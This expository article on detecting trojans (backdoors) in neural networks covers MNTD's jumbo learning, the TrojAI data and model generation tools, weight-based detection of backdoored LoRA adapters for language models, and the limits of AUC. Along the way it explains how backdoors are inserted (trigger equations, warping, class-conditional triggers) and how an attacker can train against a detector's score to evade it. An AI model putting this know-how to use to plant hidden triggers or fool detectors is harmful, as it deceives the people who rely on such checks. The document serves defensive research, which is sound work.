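# Reference Model Populations and How Well Trojan Meta-Classifiers Generalize to Unseen Attacks

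## Trojaned models and detectors that learn from example models

A trojan, or backdoor, is behavior hidden in a machine-learning model that appears only when a chosen pattern (the trigger) is present in the input. On all other inputs, a trojaned model performs about as well as a clean one, so ordinary testing tends to miss the trojan. Several research groups have built detectors by training hundreds or thousands of example networks, some clean and some deliberately trojaned, and fitting a classifier to separate the two groups. This method doesn't require a theory of what a trojan looks like inside a network, but the detector can fail badly on a model unlike any of the examples.

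The usual example is a traffic-sign classifier from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) that sorts American road signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The researchers copied some of the training images of stop signs, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto the sign in each copy, changed the label to "speed limit", and trained the network on the originals and the copies together. The network then classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. That percentage is the attack success rate, and "speed limit" is the target label, the wrong class that the trigger produces. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network also labeled the photograph a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence.

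A buyer who checked the trojaned network's accuracy on held-back images would have had little reason to suspect it, because none of those images contains the trigger. On ordinary images the trojaned network averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for a network trained without a trojan. When it was trained with a picture of a flower as the trigger, its accuracy on ordinary images was 90.2%.

### Why the verdict has to be about the model

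*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three places to look for a trojan: the training dataset, the individual inputs the model receives once it is running, and the model as a whole. Someone who receives only the finished model can't inspect the dataset, and some attacks never alter the dataset. Screening inputs starts only after deployment, when a triggered input may already be on its way. To detect a trojan before anyone uses the model, the recipient must therefore examine the model itself and decide whether it is trojaned.

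The US research program TrojAI, which ran a long series of trojan-detection competitions, chose this model-level problem for the same practical reason. In the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) note that many organizations get their models from vendors or open repositories and know little or nothing about how those models were trained. They also report that a network that keeps misclassifying one kind of input may contain a trojan or may just be badly trained, and that the resulting false alarms were a problem throughout the program.

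Trigger inversion is an alternative to learned detectors. It searches for a small change to the input that forces the model into some class, and treats unusually easy success as evidence of a trojan. It can give the buyer a candidate trigger, which a learned detector cannot. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competitions. But the search takes a lot of computation, and the defender has to repeat it for every model. *Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2019) adds that the search may have to cover every pair of source and target classes, and that it needs a strong prior idea of what triggers look like. A learned detector requires nearly all its computation up front, and once trained it can score a new model in a few forward passes, or without running the model at all.

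### Training a classifier on models

The training examples for such a detector are whole networks. Building one takes three steps.

The defender starts by training reference models, which much of the literature calls shadow models. The defender chooses which ones to trojan, so each can be labeled clean or trojaned with certainty. The full labeled set is the reference population. The defender then reduces each reference model to a feature vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and trains a meta-classifier that takes these vectors as input and outputs a score indicating whether a model is trojaned. To check a purchased model (the model under test), the defender computes its feature vector in the same way and passes it to the meta-classifier.

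In symbols, let $m_i$ be the $i$-th reference model and $b_i$ its label, 1 for trojaned and 0 for clean. Let $F$ be the function that extracts features and $h$ the meta-classifier. Training looks for the $h$ that minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(h(F(m_i)),\, b_i\big),$$

where $N$ is the size of the population and $\ell$ is a penalty for a score far from the true label. This is ordinary supervised learning, except that every training example is itself a trained network.

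Xu and colleagues tested a detector trained only on clean models, which flags any model that looks different from them. On one kind of trojan, it was nearly perfect for models that classify electricity customers as residential or commercial by their consumption, but no better than guessing for models that classify handwritten digits. Their main system, Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), therefore also trains on trojaned reference models, with attacks drawn at random from a broad distribution, a procedure they call jumbo learning.

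### Turning a network into a list of numbers

One source of features is the model's behavior on a fixed set of inputs. Suppose the model under test assigns probabilities to $c$ classes, and the defender has $k$ query inputs $x_1, \dots, x_k$. Each query yields $c$ probabilities, and joining the results end to end gives

$$F(m) = \big[\,m(x_1)\,\|\,m(x_2)\,\|\cdots\|\,m(x_k)\,\big] \in \mathbb{R}^{ck}.$$

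MNTD uses ten queries, so it represents a model with ten classes as a list of 100 numbers. A detector that works from such a list is query-based. MNTD tunes its queries together with the meta-classifier. Universal Litmus Patterns (ULPs), the method of Kolouri and colleagues, builds the same kind of list from the raw class scores, before they are converted to probabilities.

The defender does not know the trigger, and the queries need not contain it. Detection can still work if learning a trojan also changes a network's outputs on other inputs. Kolouri and colleagues found some direct support for this: images of random noise, used as queries, could expose trojaned digit classifiers, although noise was unreliable on traffic signs and on a larger set of everyday images.

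Query-based detection suits a model behind a vendor's interface, because the defender needs only its output probabilities. However, the length of the vector in the formula depends on $c$, and each position belongs to a particular class. A meta-classifier trained on ten-class digit models therefore cannot accept the vector of a three-class sign model, so with this basic form of the method, a defender needs a new population for each task.

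A weight-based detector takes its features from the model's parameters. Reese and colleagues list the common ones: the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of the weights in each layer, various norms, and singular values, which measure how strongly a weight matrix stretches its input in different directions. A typical entry is the Frobenius norm of a weight matrix $W$,

$$\|W\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}^2},$$

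a measure of the overall size of its weights.

Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, used this norm to show why a trained classifier helps detect trojans. In image classifiers from a 2022 TrojAI competition, the average norm separated clean from trojaned models no better than chance, although one might expect a trojaned network to have larger norms because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. Yet when the researchers gave a standard classifier the separate norms of all the weight tensors, it labeled 64% of held-out models correctly. The information was spread over many layers in a pattern that nobody had predicted, and the researchers say they have no strong justification for why these features should work. Their main method treats every individual weight as a possible feature and keeps the 1,000 that best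 separate the labeled models.

Weight features can also be very compact. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) examines LoRA adapters, small add-on matrices that people share online to modify a large language model. It computes five statistics for each of four weight updates in one layer of the adapter, then feeds the resulting 20 numbers into a logistic regression. One statistic is the largest singular value divided by the sum of all singular values, $\sigma_1 / \sum_j \sigma_j$, which is high when a single direction dominates the update. The defender never has to run the language model but does need the adapter's weights, which a vendor selling access through an interface would not supply.

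### Measuring a detector with AUC

Most papers in this field report a detector's quality as its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen trojaned model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* defines AUC the same way for medical tests, with diseased and healthy patients in place of trojaned and clean models.

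Suppose a detector gives three clean models scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and three trojaned models scores of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. There are nine ways to pair a trojaned model with a clean one. The trojaned model at 0.4 scores higher than two of the clean models but lower than the one at 0.6. The other two trojaned models score higher than all three clean ones. The trojaned model scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A tie would count as half a pair. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

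AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all six scores leaves it at 8/9, but a buyer who rejects every model scoring above 0.5 would then accept all three trojaned ones. According to Reese and colleagues, the TrojAI program first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes severely, and teams spent much of their effort adjusting their probabilities to avoid the penalty. The program later made AUC its main measure. That was sensible for comparing detectors, but a buyer with a single model still needs a threshold, which a high AUC does not provide.

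AUC also doesn't depend on how common trojans are, even though the share of a detector's alarms that are correct does. Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If half the models in a test set are trojaned, about 95% of its alarms are correct. If one model in a hundred is trojaned, about 15% of them are correct.

### The models sampled and the models met

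Every reference population comes out of some procedure. The defender picks an architecture, a dataset and a way of training, decides whether to insert a trojan and of what kind, and trains the network. Write $P_{\text{ref}}$ for the distribution of models and labels that this procedure generates, and $g$ for the whole detector, feature extraction included. Training seeks a $g$ with a small expected error on that distribution:

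$$R_{\text{ref}}(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(m,b)\sim P_{\text{ref}}}\big[\ell(g(m), b)\big].$$

The models that the defender will actually have to check come from some other distribution, $P_{\text{use}}$, and the error that matters is

$$R_{\text{use}}(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(m,b)\sim P_{\text{use}}}\big[\ell(g(m), b)\big].$$

Testing on a held-out part of the reference population estimates $R_{\text{ref}}$. The result is informative about $R_{\text{use}}$ only if there is reason to think the two distributions are alike, and training more models by the same procedure does not provide one. *ARCGEN* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), whose detector aims to produce similar features across architectures, formulates this problem for one kind of mismatch, in which the defender has example models from several architectures and must minimize error on models from a different architecture. The same formulation covers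 any other unseen property, meaning one absent from the reference population.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of three language models and report 100% accuracy on 100 test adapters per model. The test adapters were new, but they had the same two types of trigger and the same range of poisoning rates (the proportion of trojaned examples in the training data) as the training adapters. The result is strong evidence that the detectors recognize new adapters trojaned by the same procedure, but the test does not measure how well they would detect a different kind of trigger.

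A mismatch can arise in at least six ways, three of which concern the attack. First, the trigger may differ. The reference models may use small patches, while the model being tested responds to a faint pattern blended over the whole image, or to one of the color filters that TrojAI used to tint an entire picture. Second, the method of insertion may differ. Most reference models get their trojans from poisoned training data, as the stop-sign network did, but Xu and colleagues also describe an attack that retrains a finished model on inputs reconstructed from the model itself, and another that leaves a trojan dormant until the buyer fine-tunes the model for a new task. Third, the attacker's goal may differ. Many trojans send every triggered input to one target label, but an "all-to-all" trojan shifts each class to another, so that a triggered 3 is classified as a 4 and a triggered 4 as a 5.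 In object detection, a trigger can make the model overlook an object entirely.

The remaining differences also affect clean models, so they can cause false alarms as easily as missed trojans. The most common difference is in training data. Xu and colleagues assume the defender has far less data than the model's maker. In their experiments on small color photographs, the clean reference models reached 39% accuracy, while the clean models under test reached 61%. MNTD still detected most of the trojans despite this mismatch.

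MNTD can fail on models whose architecture is missing from its reference population. When Yang and colleagues tested it on traffic-sign models, its AUC was 0.98 on a simple convolutional network of a type included in the population and 0.47 on MobileNetV2, which was not included. They also plotted the features and found that models of different architectures fell into separate regions, even though the queries were identical.

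The training recipe most obviously affects weight-based detectors. Reese and colleagues explain that networks trained from scratch start from different random weights and end up far apart, whereas networks fine-tuned from one public model stay close to it. That closeness makes a trojan's effect on the weights much easier to pick out, so a detector developed on fine-tuned models has had an easier problem to solve.

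Xu and colleagues describe MNTD as making no assumptions about the attacker's strategy. This is a fair description of the meta-classifier, which has no built-in rule about triggers, but the procedure that generates the population does make assumptions. In the same paper, they acknowledge that their formula for random attacks does not capture every kind of trojan. They propose adding new kinds to the distribution as they appear, which a defender can do only after learning that they exist.

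## Sampling attack settings at random: jumbo learning

MNTD uses jumbo learning to produce its trojaned reference models. The procedure consists of a formula for changing an input, a rule for relabeling it, and a set of ranges from which the defender samples the attack settings at random. Together, these determine every trojan used to train the meta-classifier.

### The trigger equation

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image is a 28-by-28 grid of brightness values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Let $x$ be such an image, written as a list of 784 numbers, and $y$ the digit it shows. Xu and colleagues define the triggered image $x'$ and its new label $y'$ as

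$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\big((1-\alpha)\,t + \alpha x\big), \qquad y' = y_t.$$

The formula works pixel by pixel. The mask $m$ (unrelated to the models $m_i$ in the earlier formulas) is 1 at every pixel the trigger covers and 0 elsewhere, so it sets the trigger's shape and position. The pattern $t$ gives the trigger's brightness values. The transparency $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the original image that shows through the trigger. The target label is $y_t$.

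The formula keeps the original pixel where the mask is 0 and takes a weighted average of the pattern and the original where the mask is 1. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 pastes in an opaque patch, like the yellow square on the stop sign; Xu and colleagues call this a modification attack. A blending attack uses a mask of 1 everywhere and an $\alpha$ close to 1, which lays a faint pattern over the whole image. The formula also works for a sound recording, with the signal as $x$ and a mask that marks a stretch of time.

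### The algorithm, line by line

An attack setting is one choice of $m$, $t$, $\alpha$ and $y_t$, together with a poisoning rate $p$. The algorithm starts from a clean dataset $D$ of $n$ labeled examples and the number $U$ of trojaned models the defender wants. Its eleven lines do the following:

1. Start an empty list of models.
2. Repeat lines 3 to 10 $U$ times, once for each model.
3. Draw a random attack setting $(m, t, \alpha, y_t, p)$.
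4. Make a copy of $D$ and call it $D_{\text{troj}}$.
5. Choose $np$ of the $n$ examples, rounding down.
6. Go through the chosen examples, applying lines 7 and 8 to each.
7. Compute the triggered input with the trigger equation and give it the label $y_t$.
8. Add the triggered example to $D_{\text{troj}}$.
9. Train a network on $D_{\text{troj}}$.
10. Add the network to the list.
11. Return the list.

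Line 8 adds examples without removing any, so the network trains on each chosen image twice, once with its true label and once with the trigger and the target label. The defender trains the clean reference models on $D$ itself and varies only the random starting weights.

Here is one draw worked through. In the MNIST experiments the defender has 2% of the 60,000 training images, which is 1,200. Suppose line 3 produces a 3-by-3 mask, a transparency of 0.6, the target label 7 and a poisoning rate of 0.1. Each of the nine pixels under the mask has its own random pattern value. For a pixel where the pattern is 0.9 and the original image is 0.2, the new value is

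$$(1-0.6)\times 0.9 + 0.6\times 0.2 = 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.48.$$

The other 775 pixels keep their values. Line 5 selects 120 images, and adding their poisoned copies brings the dataset to 1,320 images, 9.1% of them poisoned. In general, a poisoning rate of $p$ gives a poisoned share of $p/(1+p)$, so at a rate of 0.5, a third of the training set is poisoned rather than half. Because line 5 selects images regardless of class, about 12 of the 120 will already be sevens, and relabeling will leave their labels unchanged.

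### The ranges

In their experiments, Xu and colleagues train both the models under test, as the attacker, and the reference population, as the defender. The settings below are for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes.

| | Defender's trojaned reference models | Attacker's patch models | Attacker's blended models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 2,048, plus 256 for validation | 256 | 256 |
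| Trigger area | 80% square patches, 2×2 to 5×5 pixels, at a random place; 20% full image | Square patches, 2×2 to 5×5 pixels, at a random place | Full image |
| Pattern values | Uniform from 0 to 1 | Uniform from 0 to 1 | Uniform from 0 to 1 |
| Transparency | Patches: 0 for a quarter of them, 0.5 to 0.8 for the rest; full image: 0.8 to 0.95 | 0 | 0.8 to 0.95 |
| Target label | Uniform over all classes | Uniform over all classes | Uniform over all classes |
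| Poisoning rate | Uniform from 0.05 to 0.5 | Uniform from 0.05 to 0.5 | Uniform from 0.05 to 0.5 |
| Data available | 2% of the training set | 50% of the training set | 50% of the training set |

The defender's column gives 20% full-image blends, 20% opaque patches and 60% semi-transparent patches, or about 410, 410 and 1,230 in a population of 2,048 trojaned models.

If a patch has to lie inside a 28-by-28 image, there are 2,606 combinations of size and position, but only about 1,640 reference models have patches. Most combinations therefore appear once or not at all, so the meta-classifier has to generalize across positions even for the kind of patch it was trained on. The sampling ranges also exclude triggers that cover more than 25 pixels but less than the whole image, and patches with a transparency between 0 and 0.5.

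The defender adapts the mask and the pattern to other kinds of data. In one-second voice commands, the trigger lasts 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 or 0.2 seconds, starts at a random point and has signal values between 0 and 0.2. In the electricity records, it covers one to five hours, with values in the same range. In movie reviews, which the classifier sorts into positive and negative, the trigger is a random one- or two-word phrase inserted at a random place. Words can't be blended, so text has no blended triggers. Queries made of words also can't be tuned in small numerical steps, so for the reviews Xu and colleagues tune the numerical vectors that represent words inside the model. This requires access to the model's embedding layer as well as its outputs.

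### How much the main test overlaps the population

The attacker's patch models come from the same distribution as the defender's opaque-patch models, and the attacker's blended models come from the same distribution as the defender's models with full-image triggers. The sizes, pattern values, transparencies, poisoning rates and target labels all match. So about 40% of the trojaned reference models have one of the two kinds of trojan in the test. The other 60% have semi-transparent patches, which the test doesn't include.

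Xu and colleagues kept the attacker's exact settings out of the reference population. On images this precaution hardly matters, because even a 2-by-2 patch on a digit has four random brightness values and would almost never be sampled twice.

The models under test are more accurate than the reference models on voice commands and digits, as well as on color photographs. Clean models under test reached 83% on voice commands, compared with 66% for the reference models, and 98% on digits, compared with 95%.

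The table gives the resulting AUCs from Xu and colleagues as percentages, so 50% is chance. "Jumbo" is the full MNTD, and "one-class" is the version that trains on clean models only. Neural Cleanse, an early trigger-inversion method, is an outside comparison. It can't handle the electricity and review models because it needs at least three classes.

| Task | Trigger | MNTD, jumbo | MNTD, one-class | Neural Cleanse |
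|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Patch | 99.77% | 61.63% | 92.43% |
| MNIST digits | Blended | 99.99% | ≤50% | 89.94% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Patch | 91.95% | 63.99% | 53.71% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Blended | 95.45% | 73.77% | 57.23% |
| Voice commands | Patch | 99.90% | 87.45% | 91.21% |
| Voice commands | Blended | 99.83% | 85.91% | 96.68% |
| Electricity records | Patch | 98.10% | 94.36% | n/a |
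| Electricity records | Blended | 99.98% | 99.98% | n/a |
| Movie reviews | Inserted phrase | 89.23% | ≤50% | n/a |

The nine jumbo results average 97.1%, the source of the paper's headline figure of 97%. This is good evidence that MNTD recognizes new examples of two attacks it trained on, even in models much more accurate than its reference models. But these are largely tests on kinds of attack seen in training, so a buyer can't use them to judge how well MNTD would detect another kind of trojan.

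The overlap also affects the comparison with Neural Cleanse. MNTD had trained on hundreds of models carrying each kind of trojan in the test, while Neural Cleanse doesn't train on example models. On movie reviews, a method called Spectral Signature scored 95.70% and beat MNTD, but it needs the training data, which a buyer usually doesn't have.

Other groups have since used jumbo learning. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022), a study of trojans in malware classifiers, trained a detector on 2,304 clean and 2,304 trojaned reference models with randomized triggers. The detector scored an AUC of 0.919 on 128 clean and 128 trojaned models. This test was somewhat harder than the original one because the attacker used an explanation method to guide the trojan, so the triggers were not simply more random draws. In 2025, Yang and colleagues still used MNTD's method to generate their trojaned reference models, with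 random patterns, sizes and transparencies. They repeated each attack setting across several architectures so that ArcGen could learn to give the matching models similar features.

### Why train on trojaned models at all

A detector that needed only clean reference models would avoid the question of which attacks to sample. The one-class version of MNTD is an attempt at this. It gives every clean reference model a score $s_i$ and looks for a threshold $\rho$ that is as high as possible while most of the scores stay above it:

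$$\min_{\theta,\,\rho,\,X}\;\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell_2(\theta) + \frac{1}{\nu N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(0,\;\rho - s_i)\; -\; \rho.$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the meta-classifier's parameters, $X$ the queries, $\ell_2(\theta)$ a penalty on large parameters, and $N$ the number of clean models. The constant $\nu$ controls the weight given to clean models that score below the threshold $\rho$. The detector flags a tested model as unusual if its score is well below $\rho$.

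Its results in the table range from a tie with jumbo learning on blended triggers in electricity records to 61.63% on MNIST patches, where jumbo learning reaches 99.77%. Xu and colleagues don't explain this pattern. One possible cause is that the attacker's clean models train on far more data than the defender's, so a detector of unusual models may react to the resulting difference instead of to a trojan. This can't be the whole explanation, because the electricity models also have a large quality gap. Whatever the cause, the objective includes no information for distinguishing differences due to a trojan from other differences, which labeled trojaned examples do provide.

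The reference models also shape MNTD's queries. Xu and colleagues found that the MNIST queries tuned with jumbo learning had mostly local patterns, while the one-class queries looked more like whole digits. They suggest that jumbo learning favors local patterns because most of its trojaned models have small local triggers. If so, the 80% share of patches in the population has affected the inputs that MNTD sends to every model it examines. Replacing the tuned queries with untuned random ones lowered the AUC by as much as 30%.

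### Attacks inside and outside the equation

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) describes a trojan with two functions. An injection function $B(x)$ puts the trigger into an input, and a label function $c(y)$ gives the output the attacker wants for an input of class $y$. In jumbo learning, $B$ is always the mask-and-blend formula, with the same $m$, $t$ and $\alpha$ for every input to a given model, and $c$ is always a constant.

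Many triggers that the defender never samples still fit this form. The mask can select four corner pixels, a heart or a watermark, and the pattern can be a photograph. An attack called SIG, which overlays wavy stripes, nearly fits, because blending in a striped pattern at high transparency gives almost the same picture with slightly less contrast. The sampler draws every pixel of the pattern independently, so in practice it will never produce stripes. A defender can fix this by changing line 3 without changing the equation.

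Image warping requires a different equation, $B(x) = W(x, M)$, because the trigger in WaNet is a slight distortion of the whole picture. Here $M$ is a field of small displacements that specifies where in the old image to read the value of each pixel in the new one. Nguyen and Tran draw random displacements on a coarse 4-by-4 grid and interpolate them smoothly over the picture.

No mask and pattern can imitate this. Suppose two images both have brightness 0.2 at some pixel, but the pixel to its right has brightness 0.8 in the first image and 0.2 in the second. A warp that moves the reading point half a pixel to the right gives 0.5 for the first image and 0.2 for the second. The trigger equation computes each new pixel from the old value of that same pixel, so it gives both images the same new value at this pixel, whatever $m$, $t$ and $\alpha$ are.

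The equation also can't represent BppAttack, but for a different reason. BppAttack reduces an image's color depth by rounding pixel values, and the equation can only scale a pixel and add a constant. *BDFirewall* (2025) tests a defense by swapping one trigger pattern for another, and it leaves warping and BppAttack out of that experiment because neither has a pattern to swap.

WaNet also changes the training procedure by adding images with a randomly altered warp and their correct labels to the usual clean and triggered images, so that only the attacker's exact warp sets off the trojan. Nguyen and Tran found that without these extra examples, networks tended to learn small pixel artifacts of the warping, and Neural Cleanse could expose them. The reference models in jumbo learning never train on near-triggers that they have to ignore.

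Other attacks use a function to compute the trigger for each input. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020), for example, replaces the fixed pattern $t$ with a generator $g(x)$. In the strict form of this attack, different images must get clearly different triggers, and a trigger made for one image must not work on another. Jumbo learning instead draws $t$ once per model, and that pattern works on every image.

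The label rule excludes more trojans. An all-to-all trojan needs a $c(y)$ that varies with the class, which the constant $y_t$ doesn't allow. In a trojan limited to one source class, the trigger changes the output for, say, stop signs but not for other signs. Jumbo learning never generates one, because line 5 takes images from every class and line 7 relabels them all. The stop-sign network of Gu and colleagues, trained with the yellow square on stop signs only, is closer to this kind of trojan than to anything in MNTD's population. The rule also excludes clean-label attacks, which put the trigger only on images already in the target class so that no label looks wrong to someone inspecting the data.

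Finally, line 9 always inserts the trojan by training on poisoned data. Tang (2020) describes TrojanNet, an attack that adds a trojan to an existing network without that training. The equation can easily describe TrojanNet's triggers, which are tiny patterns, but the algorithm never inserts a trojan this way.

MNTD can still detect some trojans from outside the distribution. Xu and colleagues report AUCs above 92% on all-to-all relabeling and on two attacks that don't poison the original dataset. Other results are more mixed. *BadBone* (2026), which plants trojans in large pretrained image networks that other people adapt, ran MNTD with 200 clean and 200 trojaned reference models. The detector gave a high probability of a trojan for BiT-M-RN50 networks but tended to miss trojans in networks built on ResNet18 and ResNet50.

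### Adding new attacks to the distribution

Xu and colleagues call jumbo learning a generic method on the ground that a defender can add new kinds of trojan to the distribution.

Some attacks are easy to add. Nguyen and Tran already generate their warps at random, so a defender could draw a new displacement field in line 3, warp the images in line 7 and add images with randomly altered warps and correct labels. An input-aware attack is harder because each draw would have to produce a working trigger generator as well as a trojaned classifier. For TrojanNet, the defender would have to replace the training step. The defender must also always decide what share of the examples to give the new family. If the total stays at 2,048 and warps take a fifth of it, the older kinds of trojan together lose about 410 examples.

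However, the defender must already know the attack. Until someone publishes warping or catches an attacker using it, a detector trained on the old population may classify models trojaned with warping as clean. *Lilith* (2026) lists many families of attack that have appeared since MNTD, including triggers made from natural reflections and from an image's frequency components. An attacker can also read the published ranges and choose settings outside them.

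An attacker who knows the trained detector can add MNTD's score to the training loss, so that MNTD rates the trojaned model as clean. Xu and colleagues report that this evades MNTD more than 99% of the time. Extending the distribution would be a poor defense here, since the attacker could train against the retrained detector's score. Xu and colleagues instead give the meta-classifier secret random weights and tune only the queries. With that change, the AUC under this attack averaged about 89% across the nine tests, though it dropped to 75.6% for blended triggers on CIFAR-10.

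*Prompting the Unseen* (2024) questions whether a detector needs this variety of attacks. Its method, BProm, uses about 20 reference models and a single kind of attack, and relies on the hypothesis that a trojan disturbs how a network separates its classes. On CIFAR-10, BProm reached an AUC of 1.0 for both patches and blends, compared with 0.92 and 0.955 for MNTD. The MNTD figures match those Xu and colleagues published, so the two detectors were probably scored on different models, and the size of the gap is uncertain. A trojan that left the separation of classes intact would be as much of a problem for BProm as an unsampled attack is for MNTD.

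## Generating a population with the TrojAI tools and rounds

The TrojAI program needed thousands of labeled models for its competitions, and its test team planned them more deliberately than is done in jumbo learning. For each round, the team listed properties that might make a trojan harder to detect, chose a few levels of each, and trained models at different combinations of those levels. The software is open source and the training models are public, so a defender can use a round's training models as a reference population or generate a new one with the tools.

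### Datagen and modelgen

*The TrojAI Software Framework* (Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley, 2020) describes a two-part set of Python tools. `datagen` builds the poisoned data, and `modelgen` trains networks on it.

Datagen works with four kinds of object. An entity is an image, a text or a piece of one, such as a street scene, the outline of a sign or a Post-it note. A transform changes an entity, for example by rotating it or applying a color filter. A merge combines two entities, usually by inserting one into the other at a fixed or random position. A pipeline is a sequence of transforms and merges. When run on a clean dataset, the pipeline writes the modified files to a separate folder. According to TrojAI's *Getting Started* guide, each modified file keeps its original's name so that the software can look up the true label in the clean dataset.

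The user then defines an experiment as three tables, one each for the training data, the clean test data and the triggered test data. Each row gives a file, its true label, the label to use in training, and whether the file contains the trigger. Because the tables are separate from the images, the user can reuse one folder of triggered images in many experiments with different poisoning rates.

Modelgen takes an experiment, a network architecture and the training settings. Its Runner component trains any number of models from one such configuration, and its ModelGenerator component executes many Runners on a single machine or a computing cluster. Modelgen then measures each model's accuracy on clean test images, on triggered test images, and on clean test images from only the attacked classes. The last measurement can reveal damage that barely changes overall accuracy. For example, if a trojan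 makes a model with 25 equally common classes misclassify a quarter of the clean images in one class, overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point.

### One configuration, from trigger to labeled model

Karra and colleagues tried out the software on MNIST with a trojan that makes the network read a four as a five. One of their configurations uses a trigger shaped like a reversed Greek lambda, always in the same place and never rotated, with a poisoning rate of 20% and training batches of 32 images. A defender would produce a labeled model from it as follows:

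1. Convert the MNIST digits to image files and list their labels.
2. Run a pipeline that inserts the lambda into images of fours and saves the results in a second folder.
3. Define an experiment in which 20% of the fours have the trigger and the training label 5.
4. Train a small convolutional network until its error on clean data stops improving.
5. Measure its accuracy on clean and triggered images. If both reach 95%, keep the model and label it trojaned.

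Three rows of the training table would look like this:

| File | True label | Training label | Triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clean four | 4 | 4 | False |
| A four with the lambda | 4 | 5 | True |
| A clean nine | 9 | 9 | False |

The percentage in step 3 is presumably a share of the fours, since fours make up only about a tenth of MNIST. The defender gets a clean reference model by training the same network on a table with no triggered rows.

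Karra and colleagues trained 15 models from this configuration, and all 15 passed the 95% test. When they inserted the lambda at a random place in each image instead, only 8 of 15 passed. Their full experiment combined six poisoning rates, two trigger shapes, fixed or random placement, rotation or no rotation, and three batch sizes. That makes 144 configurations with 15 models each, or 2,160 models in total.

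The number of usable models varied greatly between configurations. For the unrotated lambda, these are the numbers that passed out of 45, with the three batch sizes pooled:

| Placement | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 45 | 45 | 45 | 44 | 38 | 43 |
| Random | 41 | 36 | 26 | 17 | 8 | 6 |

More poisoned data can make a trojan less likely to succeed, possibly because a small mark in an unpredictable place is hard to learn. At high poisoning rates, the network would then train on many fours that look nearly alike but have conflicting labels, and would start to misread clean ones. Karra and colleagues report the effect of placement but don't explain it.

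Discarding the failed models changes the mix of attacks. The plan assigned a sixth of the models to each poisoning rate, but among the remaining models with randomly placed triggers, 31% have the lowest rate and 4% the highest. A meta-classifier trained on the remaining models would get almost all its examples of heavy poisoning from models with fixed triggers. The defender can avoid this by training extra models for the combinations that often fail, until each combination has its planned number.

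### Signs and triggers in the image rounds

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the TrojAI evaluations and built the image rounds around invented traffic signs. Its generator pastes a sign onto a photograph of a road, then varies the viewing angle, size, position, noise and weather. NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, the design page for Round 1, describes models that each distinguish five signs drawn from a pool of 600, with more than 99% accuracy. With synthetic signs, NIST could generate as much training data as it needed and knew exactly where each sign was, so the generator could place a trigger on or off the sign.

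Every trigger in Round 1 was a polygon with 3 to 12 sides and one random color, placed on the sign. NIST controlled the architecture (one of three), the size of the polygon (about 6% or 20% of the sign) and the share of poisoned images in the target class (about 10% or 50%). That share isn't comparable with MNTD's poisoning rate, which is a proportion of the whole clean dataset. With 20 equally large classes, poisoning half of one class affects only a few percent of the data.

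Round 2 added triggers that recolor the whole picture, like an Instagram filter. NIST's *image-classification-aug2020* lists five such filters. Many detection methods search for a compact patch that changes the output, and a filter has no such patch. MNTD's trigger equation also doesn't cover filters. A sepia tone, for example, computes a pixel's new red value from its old red, green and blue values, whereas the equation computes each color value from its own old value.

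The round's other two controlled factors were the number of classes (5 to 15, or 15 to 25) and the number of classes attacked (one, two or all). NIST drew the remaining properties at random and recorded them. These included the architecture, which had more than 20 options. Half the models had no rain in their images. For the other half, NIST drew the rain level from a distribution that favors light rain. It set the fog level the same way.

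NIST's *image-classification-dec2020* describes Round 3, which kept this design and added adversarial training. In adversarial training, the network also learns from correctly labeled images with small, deliberately misleading changes. NIST used two algorithms at three strengths and applied them to 10% or 30% of the training batches. This was meant to make clean models harder to fool with accidental patterns that a detector might mistake for trojans. The TrojAI guide acknowledges that such models make inserted trojans easier to study, but that researchers who use them avoid the harder problem of finding trojans in messier networks.

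#### Rules that depend on the class, place or color

A trigger in MNTD's population always sends any input to the target label. TrojAI calls this a global trigger, and it also built triggers with conditions. Let $y$ be the true class of an image, $s$ the class under attack, $y_t$ the target label and $C$ a further condition on the trigger. For an image that contains the trigger, the label in training is

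$$y' = \begin{cases} y_t & \text{if } y = s \text{ and } C \text{ holds},\\ y & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A class-conditional trigger has no further condition, so it affects only one class of sign. For a spatial-conditional trigger, $C$ requires the trigger to be in a particular place, such as the bottom left of the sign. For a spectral-conditional trigger, $C$ requires the trigger to be a particular color, so that, for example, a red polygon changes the output but a blue one of the same shape does not.

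The "otherwise" line needs its own training examples. Suppose the poisoned data contain a red polygon only on class 2, always with the label 3. The network could fit these data by learning that a red polygon means class 3 on any sign, which is a global trigger. Reese and colleagues explain that the test team therefore also put the polygon on other classes and kept their correct labels, so the network has to learn the combination of polygon and class. To teach a spatial or spectral condition the same way, a defender would include examples with the trigger in the wrong place or color and the correct label.

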